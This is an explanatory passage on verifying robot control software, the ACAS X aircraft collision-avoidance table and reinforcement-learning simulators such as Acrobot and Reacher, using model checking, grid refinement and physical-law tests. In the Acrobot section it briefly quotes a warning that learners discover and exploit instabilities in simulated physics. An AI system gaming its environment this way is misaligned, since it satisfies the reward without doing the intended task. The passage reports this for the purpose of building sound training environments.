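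In the paper's example, the robot has to turn 45 degrees at 15 degrees per time unit, which takes 3 time units. This is how a RoboSim simulation with a cycle length of 1 and no pause would run if an obstacle appeared at time 2:

| Time | Obstacle reading | Commands |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Drive forward |
| 1 | No | None |
| 2 | Yes | Stop, then turn |
| 3 and 4 | Not used | None |
| 5 | Not used | Drive forward |

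The robot does not react to obstacles while turning, so the programmer has to decide whether the simulation should store any that the sensor detects during a turn. Cavalcanti and colleagues say this depends on the lengths of the cycle and the turn. The robot may need to react to the obstacle immediately after a quick turn, but after a slow one the obstacle may no longer matter, and the simulation should clear the old reading unless the sensor still detects something.

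In the RoboSim model, each new reading replaces the last, so the robot keeps no record of earlier obstacles. A simulation that kept such a record could stop the robot in a cycle whose reading shows a clear path. FDR would reject this simulation, because the comparison allows an obstacle event only if the latest reading reports one. A designer who wants the robot to keep a record of obstacles must therefore include it in the design.

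### Can the design run in cycles?

FDR can check whether any simulation with a given cycle length could follow the design. Cavalcanti and colleagues call this schedulability. The check relies on assumptions that programmers usually make without stating them:

- No event happens between sample times, the moments when the simulation reads its sensors.
- The robot gives each command at most once per cycle.
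- Reading, calculating and sending commands take no time, and nothing else happens until the next cycle.

FDR combines the design with these assumptions and checks for a deadlock, a state in which no event can occur, not even a `tock`.

The researchers' first design failed this check because it lacked the wait in step 1. If the robot started in front of an obstacle, it had to drive forward, stop and turn at the same moment. Driving forward and turning both use the command `move`, with different speeds, but the assumptions allow only one `move` per cycle. FDR returned this run as a counterexample. With the wait, the robot gives the second `move` command in a later cycle.

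The cycle length can also conflict with the design's timers.

| Cycle length | Sample times after the turn starts | Result for a turn that ends at time 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | Schedulable |
| 2 | 0, 2, 4 | Deadlock |
| 3 | 0, 3 | Schedulable |

The design requires a command to drive forward at time 3, before any more time passes. A simulation with a cycle length of 2 cannot give a command until time 4, so the combined model is stuck. A programmer who waited for the next cycle would make the robot turn for 4 time units, or 60 degrees instead of 45. A simulation with a cycle length of 3 avoids this problem, but it must leave out the optional pause, which would end between sample times.

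The schedulability check passes a cycle of 3 but not a cycle of 2, even though the robot looks for obstacles less often with the longer cycle. If the robot drives 0.9 metres in each cycle and its sensor has a range of 0.5 metres, it can hit a wall that was out of range at the last reading. The check doesn't find this crash because it assumes that no event happens between readings. The same gap between readings caused the missed collisions in Gu's car model.

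Cavalcanti and colleagues acknowledge that a longer cycle needs a separate, informal argument that the sensor's range is long enough. The assumption that calculations take no time also needs support. In *Engineering safe robotics software from simulation models via RoboSim*, Ribeiro, Almeida and colleagues generate code for a firefighting drone that aborts its mission if it loses contact with its base. The code keeps the timing of the RoboSim model only if all the work in a cycle finishes before the cycle ends, so an engineer also has to analyse the longest time that work could take.

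### Does the simulation follow the design?

Even if a suitable simulation exists, a programmer may write a different one. FDR therefore also checks whether the simulation refines the design, meaning that the design allows everything the simulation can do. The check covers the order and timing of readings and commands, and whether the simulation can get stuck or run forever without any visible activity. This check also applies the assumptions about cycles to the design.

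A simulation doesn't have to include every behaviour the design allows. Cavalcanti and colleagues wrote one simulation without the pause after stopping and another with a pause of one time unit, and both passed the check.

However, the two simulated robots turn by different amounts. The clock starts when the robot detects the obstacle, before any pause, so the robot turns for 3 time units (45 degrees) without a pause but only 2 (30 degrees) with one. FDR accepts both simulations because the design allows both turns. To get 45 degrees every time, the designer would have to reset the clock after the pause.

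Cavalcanti and colleagues also put six mistakes into the simulation, one at a time:

| Mistake | Effect |
|---|---|
| Missing command to drive forward | The robot does not start moving |
| Missing boundary between cycles | The robot can call `move` twice in one cycle |
| Missing condition for turning | The robot can turn when there is no obstacle |
| Swapped conditions | The robot turns if the path is clear and drives on if it is blocked |
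| Extra transition back to driving | The robot can ignore an obstacle |
| Condition checked one cycle too early | The robot reacts to an old reading |

The refinement check caught all six. Ordinary testing would probably reveal the swapped conditions within seconds, but it could easily miss the extra transition, because the robot might still react to most obstacles. FDR looks for any run that the design forbids, however rare. Readers can download the models, including deliberately faulty ones, from the University of York's *SimFW* page to repeat the checks.

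According to *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026), a RoboChart user can request a simple check, such as a deadlock check, without knowing the details of the CSP translation, but needs a deeper understanding of it for complex refinement properties.

### Three further robots

Cavalcanti and colleagues applied the method to three more robots. The first drives in a square and avoids obstacles. In one version, its design has time limits of 4, 8 and 12 units, and the longest schedulable cycle is 4, their greatest common divisor. Cycles of 1 and 2 also work. If the robot may instead wait for 2, 3 or 4 units after a collision, the possible wait of 3 rules out a cycle of 2.

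The second robot belongs to a swarm that pushes a large object towards a goal. Its design passed the schedulability check, but the researchers found several modelling mistakes during verification. For example, deciding where each cycle should end was hard, because the simulation must not check the goal sensor twice in the same cycle.

The third robot follows the Alpha Algorithm, a method for controlling a swarm. Its design has one state machine for movement and another for communication, and the researchers checked the movement machine separately. They found that the robot could give two conflicting `move` commands in one cycle and had to add a wait of one time unit, as in the obstacle-avoiding robot.

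These faults are better evidence for pre-analysis than the ones Gu planted in the car model, because the researchers did not add them deliberately. But the researchers were checking their own designs with their own method, and they do not report how long it would have taken to find the faults by running the simulations.

The models are also small. The obstacle-avoiding robot's simulation has four main states, one clock, one sensor input and two commands. Cavalcanti and colleagues give no state counts for any of the robots. They say that model checking was feasible for these examples but recommend proof with a theorem prover for larger ones. FDR can handle much larger models. *Formally Verified Animation for RoboChart using Interaction Trees* (Ye, Foster and Woodcock, 2023) cites a capacity of 10¹² compressed states, or about 10²⁰ uncompressed ones, for a version that runs on a computer cluster.

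### What it could catch for a learner

RoboSim was not made for reinforcement learning, and none of the four robots learns. But a training environment also runs in cycles, with one call to `step` in each, so it can contain the same mistakes, and these could be silent faults. If the environment checked a condition one cycle too early, the effects of the learner's actions would depend on old readings. If it sometimes ignored obstacles, the learner might treat them as less dangerous than they are. If a timer did not fit the cycle, the learner could get used to 60-degree turns when the real robot turns 45 degrees.

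To check such an environment, someone would first need to write a design describing how it should respond to events. A learner's policy changes during training, so the model could replace it with a component that may choose any available action in each cycle. RoboChart permits such open choices. FDR's result would then apply to every policy, but the number of behaviours could become very large. The check would also miss faults in the connection between the environment and the training program, since neither diagram includes that program.

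### Adding the physical robot

The 2019 version of RoboSim describes only the control software, not the robot's surroundings or the physical effects of commands such as `move`. FDR can therefore prove that the robot gives the stop command in the same cycle that it detects an obstacle, but not that the robot stops before hitting it.

*Safety assurance of an industrial robotic control system using hardware/software co-verification* (2021) addresses part of this problem by connecting a RoboChart model of the software to a model of the hardware in Simulink, a common engineering simulation tool. *Diagrammatic physical robot models* (Miyazawa, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2025) adds physics to RoboSim itself. Its diagrams show the robot's rigid parts, joints, motors and sensors, and include differential equations that describe how these behave. A separate diagram, the platform mapping, connects the software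 to the hardware, for instance by defining which sensor voltage counts as an obstacle.

Miyazawa and colleagues again use the obstacle-avoiding robot as their example, now with two motors and 24 infrared sensors. They combine FDR with Flow*, a model checker for continuous motion, and can express a property that could not be expressed in the software model: once an obstacle is closer than a distance *d*, the torque of both motors is zero after *t* time units. This is closer to what a designer wants to know, though a robot can keep rolling for a while after the torque reaches zero. The user also has to enter physical constants, such as the motors' electrical resistance, and if one is wrong, the proof would not apply to the real robot.

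Modelling sensor noise would also require probabilities. Du, Cavalcanti and Nie's *RoboSimVer* presents a tool that translates RoboSim models into networks of timed automata, which UPPAAL uses, and into a version with probabilities. A modeller could in principle use the probabilistic version to estimate how often a noisy sensor makes the robot miss an obstacle.

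## Aircraft collision avoidance: how grid resolution changes the answer

ACAS X warns pilots of an imminent mid-air collision and tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed it as a successor to TCAS, the system large passenger aircraft already carry. A regulation from the European Union (2025) allows airliners to carry a version called ACAS Xa instead of TCAS.

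The ACAS X policy is a large table of numbers that its designers computed from a probabilistic model of two aircraft, using dynamic programming rather than trial and error. But the table depends on the model just as a learned policy would. Given enough trials, a learner trained in the same model with the same cost function would approach the same policy, including its faults.

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, checked such a table with a probabilistic model checker they wrote themselves. They had no access to the current version of ACAS X, so they used an earlier one, which Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011) describe in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*.

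### Two aircraft and a slow pilot

The model covers the last 40 seconds before two aircraft pass each other. One carries ACAS X, and the other is the "intruder". The state consists of their difference in height (up to 1,000 feet either way), each aircraft's climb rate (from −2,500 to 2,500 feet per minute), the latest advisory, and whether the pilot is following it. The model defines a near collision as the aircraft being within 100 feet (30 metres) of each other in height when they pass.

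Once a second, ACAS X either issues an advisory or does nothing. Each second, the pilot has a one in six chance of responding to a first advisory and a one in five chance of responding to a later, stronger one. The pilot takes five seconds on average to respond to a first advisory, but in 16% of cases still hasn't responded after ten. Any aircraft not following an advisory changes its climb rate at random.

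Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos set penalties of 1 for a near collision, 0.01 for a first alert, 0.01 for a reversal between climb and descent, and 0.009 for a strengthened advisory. They set a reward of 0.0001 for each second without an advisory. They admit choosing these values "somewhat arbitrarily".

Dynamic programming starts at the moment when the aircraft pass and works backwards. If *J*ₜ(*s*) is the lowest expected cost from state *s* with *t* seconds left, then:

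*J*ₜ(*s*) = minimum over advisories *a* of [cost of *a* in *s* + average of *J*ₜ₋₁ over the possible next states]

In one of Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos's examples, the expected cost at one point is 0.012 for an advisory to descend, 0.013 for no advisory and 0.020 for an advisory to climb, so the system advises the pilot to descend.

### From smooth motion to jumps

A computer can only fill in this table for a finite number of states, so the model needs two approximations.

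The first simplifies the random accelerations, which follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 feet per second squared. The finite model allows each aircraft only three values: 0 with probability 2/3, and 5.2 up or down with probability 1/6 each. The standard deviation stays the same:

√(1/6 × 5.2² + 1/6 × 5.2²) ≈ 3

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos's report gives the outer values as 3 instead of 5.2, with the same probabilities, which would reduce the standard deviation to 1.7. This may only be a misprint, but the same mistake in the program would make the aircraft too predictable without raising an error.

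The second approximation puts heights and climb rates on a grid, originally with points every 100 feet and every 250 feet per minute. The actual values rarely fall exactly on a point, so the model divides the probability among the nearest ones. For example, a height difference of 30 feet becomes 0 feet with probability 70% and 100 feet with probability 30%. The average is still 30 feet, but the height difference now jumps randomly between grid points instead of changing smoothly.

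Suppose two aircraft start at the same height and one climbs 500 feet per minute faster than the other. The gap should grow by 8.3 feet per second and reach 200 feet after 24 seconds. On the 100-foot grid, the gap instead has an 8.3% chance each second of jumping by 100 feet, and otherwise stays the same. Even without random accelerations, the model can therefore produce a near collision between aircraft that should be safely apart.

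| Height grid | Chance of a jump each second | Chance that the gap is 100 feet or less after 24 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 feet | 8.3% | 39% |
| 50 feet | 16.7% | 21% |
| 20 feet | 41.7% | 3% |
| Continuous motion | – | 0% |

The effect on ACAS X is smaller than this, because the system can respond to each jump with an advisory.

A finer grid is expensive because refining all three variables multiplies the number of points three times over.

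| Points per variable | Combinations of height difference and climb rates | States in the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 9,261 | 4,815,720 |
| 101 | 1,030,301 | 535,756,520 |

The full model multiplies the number of combinations by 13 for the advisory and the pilot's response, and by 40 for the seconds. PRISM, a standard probabilistic model checker, could load a simplified version of the model but not analyse it. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou's program keeps only one second's values in memory at a time, which cuts memory use to 2.5%.

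### What a finer grid changed

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou first checked the original policy on finer and finer grids, and the estimated probability of a near collision fell. Refining only the height grid had almost the same effect as refining all three variables, while refining only the climb rates had much less effect. This fits the example above, in which the jumps in height cause the error.

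They also computed a new policy on a grid twice as fine and compared it with the original. Collisions were likely in these encounters, so the figures are not rates per flight.

| Policy's height grid | Height grid used for the check | Near collisions per 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 100 feet | 50 feet | 4.85 |
| 50 feet | 50 feet | 4.19 |
| 100 feet | 10 feet | 2.90 |
| 50 feet | 10 feet | 2.31 |
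| 100 feet | None (simulation) | 2.48–2.58 |
| 50 feet | None (simulation) | 2.06–2.16 |

The simulations move the aircraft continuously, so they are the best guide to the right answer within the model. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou ran almost 39 million of them for the original policy. The check on the 50-foot grid gave nearly twice the simulated rate, and the check on the 10-foot grid was still about 15% too high.

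Here the coarse grid exaggerated the danger, much as coarse settings caused false alarms for the bouncing ball. But von Essen and Giannakopoulou warn that a coarse grid won't always do this. If the model counted only gaps of *less* than 100 feet as near collisions, as Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos do, a final gap of 50 feet on the 100-foot grid would count as a near collision only half the time.

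A policy therefore needs checking on a finer grid than the one that produced it. Dynamic programming chooses the actions that score best on its own grid, including any that score well only because of the grid's errors, and a check on the same grid repeats those errors. A finer grid can also change how two policies compare. On the 50-foot grid, the new policy had fewer near collisions and slightly fewer alerts than the original. On the 10-foot grid, it still had fewer near collisions but more alerts.

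### The same costs on a finer grid

The new policy in the table used different costs from the original. When von Essen and Giannakopoulou kept the original costs and only refined the grid, the new policies caused significantly more near collisions than the original policy and gave fewer alerts.

The new policies had a better total score, so this was not a mistake in the calculation. With a penalty of 0.01 per alert and 1 per near collision, an alert is worthwhile only if it reduces the probability of a near collision by at least about one percentage point. The coarse grid probably made collisions look more likely, so more alerts passed this test. Its error in effect added a safety margin, which the finer grid removed.

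Von Essen and Giannakopoulou therefore recommend choosing the costs again for each grid. Their program takes targets for near collisions, alerts and other events, and searches for costs that meet them all. With a finer height grid, it found policies with about 15% fewer near collisions than the original and no worse results on the other targets. Refining only the climb-rate grid reduced near collisions by less than 1%, while refining everything reduced them by about 17%. They advise refining the height grid first if memory is limited.

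### Three ways to fail

A single average can hide rare but serious failures, so von Essen and Giannakopoulou also wrote queries in PCTL, a temporal logic with probabilities. The checker calculates the answer to each query for every starting state on the grid.

| Event | Highest probability from any starting state |
|---|---|
| Near collision | 6.92 in 10,000 |
| Near collision, given that the pilot always responds at once | 2.30 in 100 million |
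| No advisory despite a more than 10% chance of a near collision | 0.3% |

The first two figures differ by a factor of 30,000, so almost all near collisions in the model involve a pilot who responds late or not at all. Refining the grid changed the estimates by a factor of only about two, so an error in the assumed response times could easily affect them more.

The checker also produced likely runs that end in a near collision despite an obedient pilot. One goes as follows:

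| Seconds before passing | What happens |
|---|---|
| 40 | The ACAS X aircraft is 1,000 feet below the intruder and climbs at 2,500 feet per minute. The intruder descends at 250. |
| 22 | The gap has shrunk to 150 feet, and the intruder's climb rate starts to increase. |
| 15 | The ACAS X aircraft is 50 feet above the intruder. ACAS X advises a descent, just as the intruder's climb rate starts to fall. |
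| 14 | ACAS X advises a steeper descent. |
| 0 | The aircraft pass 100 feet apart. |

No alert is needed at first, because the aircraft would pass more than 800 feet apart on their original courses. ACAS X then directs its own aircraft to descend to avoid a climbing intruder, but the intruder stops climbing. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou find it encouraging that such a likely run to a collision requires a manoeuvre this complicated. The final gap is also exactly at the limit, so the run would not count as a near collision under Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos's definition. Replaying the run in continuous simulation would show whether the grid had caused this result, and von Essen and Giannakopoulou planned to add this feature.

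The third event in the table of probabilities, silence before a likely collision, occurs when the aircraft are close together. If both fly level at nearly the same height, ACAS X gives no advisory in the final seconds. At the assumed acceleration of a quarter of gravity, an aircraft needs about five seconds to move 100 feet up or down once the pilot responds. A later alert would add a penalty of 0.01 without preventing the collision, so the policy doesn't issue one. However, the pilot could mistake the silence for an all-clear.

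Another query searches for advisories that switch off and then on again. In one run, ACAS X issues a "climb" advisory to a descending pilot, cancels it two seconds later when the intruder levels off, and issues a "descend" advisory one second after that. The cost function may encourage this, because changing directly from "climb" to "descend" has a cost of 0.01, while cancelling the advisory for a second and starting a new one has a cost of 0.01 − 0.0001 = 0.0099. A designer could add a penalty for restarting too soon, but the model stores only the last advisory, so the penalty would require an extra variable and a larger table.

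### Motion, grid or costs?

These failures have different causes, and a finer grid corrects only one of them.

| Source of the fault | Example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Motion model | Pilots respond more slowly than the model assumes | Run the policy in a different model or compare it with recorded flights |
| Grid | Aircraft jump 100 feet at a time | Repeat the check on a finer grid or in continuous simulation |
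| Costs | The system stays silent to save the cost of an alert | Query the unwanted behaviour directly |

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou changed only the grid and the costs. Their continuous simulations use the grid model's equations and pilot model, so they can't reveal a fault in either. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn that a policy designed for pilots who always respond the same way can become less safe when real pilots don't.

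In their 2011 report, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos also tested their policies on a million encounters from a different motion model, based on nine months of radar data. The best policy with the original alert cost had about 9 near collisions per 10,000 encounters, while TCAS had 113 with a similar number of alerts. They then computed a policy from three motion models, using whichever gave the worst result at each step. This reduced near collisions to 3 per 10,000 but raised the share of encounters with an alert from 93% to 96%.

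### What later checks found

Genin, Schmidt and colleagues (2016) later had access to newer versions of ACAS X. In *Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system*, they again calculated the probabilities of near collisions and unwanted sequences of advisories. They confirmed many of their observations in more detailed simulations of the full system, which helps guard against errors caused by the grid.

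In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) modelled the aircraft's motion with continuous equations instead of a grid. They used a theorem prover to work out where each advisory is certain to prevent a near collision if both aircraft otherwise fly straight. They then compared these safe regions with the advisory in the ACAS X table at each of its 649 billion grid points.

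With a pilot delay of three seconds, 2.3% of the points were counterexamples. At these points, the table's advisory was not provably safe, but a different advisory was. In one such case, the table's estimate of when the aircraft would pass was inaccurate, and the designers began to improve it.

Many of the counterexamples were harmless because ACAS X would have corrected its advice a few seconds later. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues allowed for one such correction. Between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples remained, depending on the assumed pilot delay and acceleration.

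One of the clearest faults involved a "do not climb" advisory. The ACAS X aircraft was 600 feet below the intruder and climbing at 1,980 feet per minute, while the intruder was descending at 1,500. If both had kept these rates, they would have passed after 20 seconds with a gap of 560 feet. If the pilot had stopped climbing at once and received no further advice, the gap would have been about 30 feet. The ACAS X team had independently found the same behaviour in simulations and was already correcting it.

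The newer table has an uneven grid, with a height point every 50 feet near the intruder's height and much wider gaps further away. This puts the detail where a collision is most likely, but the grid can still mislead. Between grid points, ACAS X averages the scores of the surrounding points, and this can select an advisory that is not the best at any of them. Here is a made-up example in which the lowest cost wins:

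| Advisory | Cost at one point | Cost at the next point | Average halfway between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Descend | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Level off | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Checking the two grid points would find only "climb" and "descend", but an aircraft halfway between them would receive "level off". Jeannin and colleagues checked only the grid points and left the spaces between them to future work.

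Their proofs also assume that the intruder never changes course, which rules out the run in which it climbs and then stops climbing. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) drops this assumption and treats the encounter as a game in which the intruder may make the worst possible move. It proves that, under certain conditions, the other pilot can always avoid a collision if the intruder's acceleration stays within a known limit.

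## Acrobot and Reacher: auditing shipped benchmarks with physical laws

Many training environments are ordinary programs with no formal model for a model checker to search. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, 2026) checks such programs by recording runs and testing whether the numbers satisfy equations that must hold if the physics is correct.

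This is not model checking, because it examines only the recorded runs and doesn't search for others.

| | Model checking | Physical-law test |
|---|---|---|
| What it examines | Possible behaviours of a formal model | Recorded runs of the simulator itself |
| What the user must supply | A formal model and properties | Correct equations and runs from a trusted reference |
| What a pass means | A proof or an estimate about the model | No violation found in these runs |

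The test runs on the same program that trains the learner, so translation into another language can't introduce mistakes. But it requires already knowing the correct physics, and it can miss a fault that also affects the reference.

### Constraints and conserved quantities

Acrobot is a chain of two links that hangs from a fixed pivot, with a motor only at the joint between the links. According to the Farama Foundation's *Acrobot* page, the learner must swing the free end above a certain height and loses 1 point for each step. It observes six numbers: the cosine and sine of each joint angle, and the speeds ω₁ and ω₂ at which the angles change.

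Some equations are constraints, which must hold at every moment of every run. For any angle θ, for example:

cos²θ + sin²θ − 1 = 0

If the cosine is 0.8 and the sine is 0.6, the left side is 0.64 + 0.36 − 1 = 0. If a programming mistake replaces the sine with 0.9, the left side is 0.45.

Other equations concern conserved quantities, which can differ between runs but stay constant during each one. Without friction and with the motor off, Acrobot's energy is conserved:

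*E* = (1.75 + 0.5 cos θ₂)ω₁² + (1.25 + 0.5 cos θ₂)ω₁ω₂ + 0.625ω₂² − 14.7 cos θ₁ − 4.9 cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

The coefficients in this formula come from the links' masses and lengths and the strength of gravity. If a simulator sets the second link's mass to 1.3 instead of 1, the simulated arm still conserves its own energy, but the value of this formula changes during a run.

Reacher is a flat robot arm with two joints that moves its fingertip towards a target. Its joint angles and link lengths (0.1 and 0.11 metres) determine the fingertip's position:

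*x* = 0.1 cos θ₁ + 0.11 cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

The observation also gives the fingertip's position relative to the target, so a test can compare the two. Reacher has five constraints: one for each angle, one for each fingertip coordinate, and one that keeps the fingertip at the target's height.

A simulator can satisfy the equations and still be wrong. For example, a simulated Acrobot that never moved would satisfy both angle constraints and conserve energy.

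Motors and friction change a robot's energy, but the change must match the work they do. Suppose a motor applies a torque of 1 newton-metre for 0.05 seconds while its joint speeds up from 2 to 3 radians per second. The added energy is 1 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 joules if calculated from the starting speed, but 0.125 joules if calculated from the average speed. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael used this kind of energy balance to recover the friction in a damped Acrobot from recorded runs. The method worked in 14 of 15 settings when they used average values, with errors of at most 0.33%. It worked in only two when they used starting values, and the friction was wrong by up to 96%. As with the bouncing ball, a poor approximation in the checker could make a correct simulator look faulty.

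### Finding the broken equation

The first stage, screening, compares the simulator with the reference:

1. Record eight runs of each.
2. For each run, calculate how far the numbers depart from each equation. For energy, this is the amount of variation during the run.
3. For each equation, test whether the departures are larger in the suspect simulator than in the reference.

Comparing the departures with zero would not work, because rounding and integration errors affect even a correct simulator. Screening also ignores departures below 10⁻⁸.

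There are 12,870 ways to divide 16 runs into two groups of eight. The probability that the eight largest departures all come from the suspect simulator by chance is therefore 1 in 12,870, or about 0.00008. This is well below the threshold of 0.01, even after a correction for testing several equations.

Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael also tried cutting each run into four blocks to get more data points. Blocks from the same run tend to resemble each other, as successive camera images did in the obstacle-detector study, so this method raised too many false alarms. The rate was 2.6% in 500 comparisons between healthy Acrobots with sensor noise, instead of the intended 1%. With whole runs, the rates in all settings were consistent with 1%.

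### Finding the wrong constant

The second stage, attribution, looks for a physical constant that explains the broken equation. For Acrobot, the program searches the suspect simulator's runs for a formula whose value stays the same, which should be that simulator's own energy formula. It then changes one constant at a time in the correct energy formula to see whether the result can match the formula found in the runs.

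The search first has to exclude formulas that are constant whatever the physics, such as ω₁ × (cos²θ₁ + sin²θ₁ − 1), which is always zero. Acrobot has 14 independent formulas of this kind, and the search finds only these unless an algebraic step removes them.

The ratios between the coefficients in the energy formula help to identify which constant is wrong. In the correct formula, the coefficients of the last two terms are 14.7 and 4.9, a ratio of 3. With a mass of 1.3, they become 17.64 and 6.37, and the ratio falls to 2.77. With the wrong gravity, the ratio stays at 3, but both coefficients change relative to those of the terms that contain speeds.

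If no single constant fits, for instance because a term is missing from the equations of motion, the program reports that a wrong constant cannot explain the fault. On a fault-free simulator, it should report that the formula is consistent with the specification.

### Fifteen planted faults

To test the method, Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael wrote their own versions of Acrobot and Reacher and planted 15 faults, one at a time.

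| Type of fault | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong constant | 7 | Second link has a mass of 1.3 instead of 1 |
| Wrong equations of motion | 2 | Missing term |
| Wrong numerical method | 2 | Integration step of 0.2 seconds instead of 0.005 |
| Wrong observation | 4 | Two entries swapped |

The audit also included two controls with correct physics but different random seeds. It was compared with three standard statistical tests on the raw observations and a paired test that compares two simulators row by row after identical starts.

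| Method | Different starts, no noise | Same starts, no noise | Same starts, noise of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 12 faults, 1 false alarm | 6 faults | 6 faults |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 10 faults, 1 false alarm | 6 faults | 7 faults |
| Neural network classifier | 12 faults, 1 false alarm | 8 faults | 8 faults |
| Paired difference | Not applicable | 15 faults | 15 faults |
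| Physical laws | 15 faults | 15 faults | 12 faults |

All three standard tests raised a false alarm on the healthy Acrobot when the seed changed, because a new seed starts the arm in different positions, which changes the observations even though the physics is the same. The starting position doesn't affect whether energy stays constant.

The paired test is better than screening at detecting faults in noisy data, but it shows only that the two simulators' observations differ. Screening also identified the right equations for every fault it detected.

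Without noise, attribution found the correct constant for all seven faults of that type, with an error of less than one part in a million. At a noise level of 0.001, it found only two, both link lengths in Reacher. For Acrobot's energy, it failed even at a noise level of 0.00001, so Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael recommend attribution for simulators but not for recordings from real robots.

They conclude that screening can find the broken equation because it has a list of named equations, not because their method puts the constraints into an exact standard form called a reduced Gröbner basis. An ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test identified the right equations for 14 of the 15 faults when they gave it the departures from each equation instead of the raw observations. Screening still worked for 14 or 15 faults when every coefficient in the equations was wrong by about 0.01%. The exact algebra is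 necessary only for deciding whether two sets of constraints are equivalent. An engineer who knows a simulator's physical laws could therefore get most of the benefit with a standard statistical test.

The planted faults were also easier to find than some real ones would be, because each faulty simulator had only one fault and screening could use a reference with a very short integration step.

### Acrobot's integration step

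The shipped version of Acrobot uses an integration step of 0.2 seconds. At that step size, numerical error changes the arm's energy so much that it can hide a wrong mass or length. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael measured this effect by simulating the same total time with shorter steps.

| Integration step | Relative energy drift | Smallest error localised in a link's mass or length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds (shipped) | 0.00355 | None, even at 30% |
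| 0.05 seconds | 0.0000042 | 0.1% or less |
| 0.01 seconds | 0.000000015 | 0.1% or less |

Making the step four times shorter reduced the drift by a factor of about 850. This is typical of the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method that Acrobot uses, for which the drift is roughly proportional to the fifth power of the step length (4⁵ = 1,024).

Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael conclude that energy is not a usable test of Acrobot as shipped. This conclusion may be slightly too strong. With a mass error of 30%, the energy varied 3.3 times as much as in the reference, but the *p*-value was 0.017, above the threshold of 0.01. With more than eight runs of each simulator, the test might have detected the error.

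The drift doesn't necessarily harm training. It amounted to only about 0.4% over 100 seconds, the longest an Acrobot episode can last (500 steps of 0.2 seconds). But larger numerical errors can matter. *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018), which presents another set of training environments, warns that learners are good at discovering and exploiting instabilities in the simulated physics.

Anyone using the energy test should shorten the integration step without changing the decision period. Acrobot uses a single setting for both, so reducing it to 0.05 seconds would also make the learner act four times as often and cut the longest episode from 100 seconds to 25. The simulator should instead take four 0.05-second integration steps per action.

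A shorter step can also show whether the integration or the equations are at fault. Energy drift caused by the integration keeps shrinking as the step gets shorter, so drift that levels off well above rounding error suggests a fault in the equations. Gymnasium's Acrobot has an option to use the equations from an early paper, which the Farama Foundation says lacked some terms. With these equations, the drift never falls much below 0.00017, however short the step is.

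### Reacher's outdated fingertip position

In Reacher, Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael found a fault they had not planted. Deviations from the angle constraints were close to the limit of floating-point precision, but deviations from the fingertip equations were about a billion times larger.

The cause was a timing error in how Gymnasium uses MuJoCo, the physics engine behind Reacher. As MuJoCo's *Simulation* page explains, the function `mj_step` first calculates quantities that depend on the current state and then advances the state. After each step, Gymnasium's observation therefore combines joint angles from the new state with a fingertip position calculated before the state advanced.

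The typical error was 6 × 10⁻⁹, and Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael say it doesn't change anyone's training results. It appeared in all six software configurations they tested and in both versions of Reacher. Adding a call to `mj_forward`, which recalculates the fingertip position from the new state, reduced the error to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷.

The error is tiny because Reacher also uses a Runge–Kutta method, whose last trial position in each step is very close to the final one. With a simpler integrator, the fingertip position could be a whole integration step (0.01 seconds) out of date. At a speed of 0.5 metres per second, that would be an error of 5 millimetres.

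Gymnasium's maintainers already knew about this kind of delay. The Farama Foundation's release announcement, *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, mentions positions that are one `mj_step` behind and lists corrections to some of the extra information the environments return. The fingertip observation still has the delay.

Developers also found a larger timing fault without the physical-law test. According to the version history on the Farama Foundation's *Reacher* page, the distance reward used the state from before the physics step until version 5 corrected it. A Reacher step lasts 0.02 seconds, so if the fingertip was moving at 0.5 metres per second, the reward used a position 1 centimetre behind the current one. None of Reacher's five equations includes the reward, so the test could not have detected this fault.

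Version 5 also corrected a robot with less friction under its right foot than its left, and a contact-force penalty that had always been zero. The physical-law test does not cover walking robots, because their contact with the ground breaks the simple conservation laws. As a control, Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael ran their search on the walking robots Hopper and HalfCheetah, and it correctly found no equations.

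### Comparing 350 pairs of releases

Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael also checked whether the physics of shipped environments had changed between releases. They ran both releases in each pair from the same starting states with the same actions. If the code had not changed, the results should be identical to the last bit.

They compared 275 pairs for five simple environments, including Acrobot, and 75 pairs for MuJoCo environments, and found no evidence of a change in the physics. All 275 simple pairs were identical. Most MuJoCo pairs were also identical or differed by less than 10⁻¹⁴. These small differences probably arose because a newly compiled physics library did the same calculations in a different order, which can change the result in floating-point arithmetic. For example, on most computers, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

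Thirteen pairs seemed to show a much larger change. They all involved an inverted double pendulum, a chaotic system in which tiny differences grow exponentially.

| Steps in one of the pairs | Difference between the releases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000000000000002 |
| 100 | 0.000000005 |
| 400 | 0.06 |

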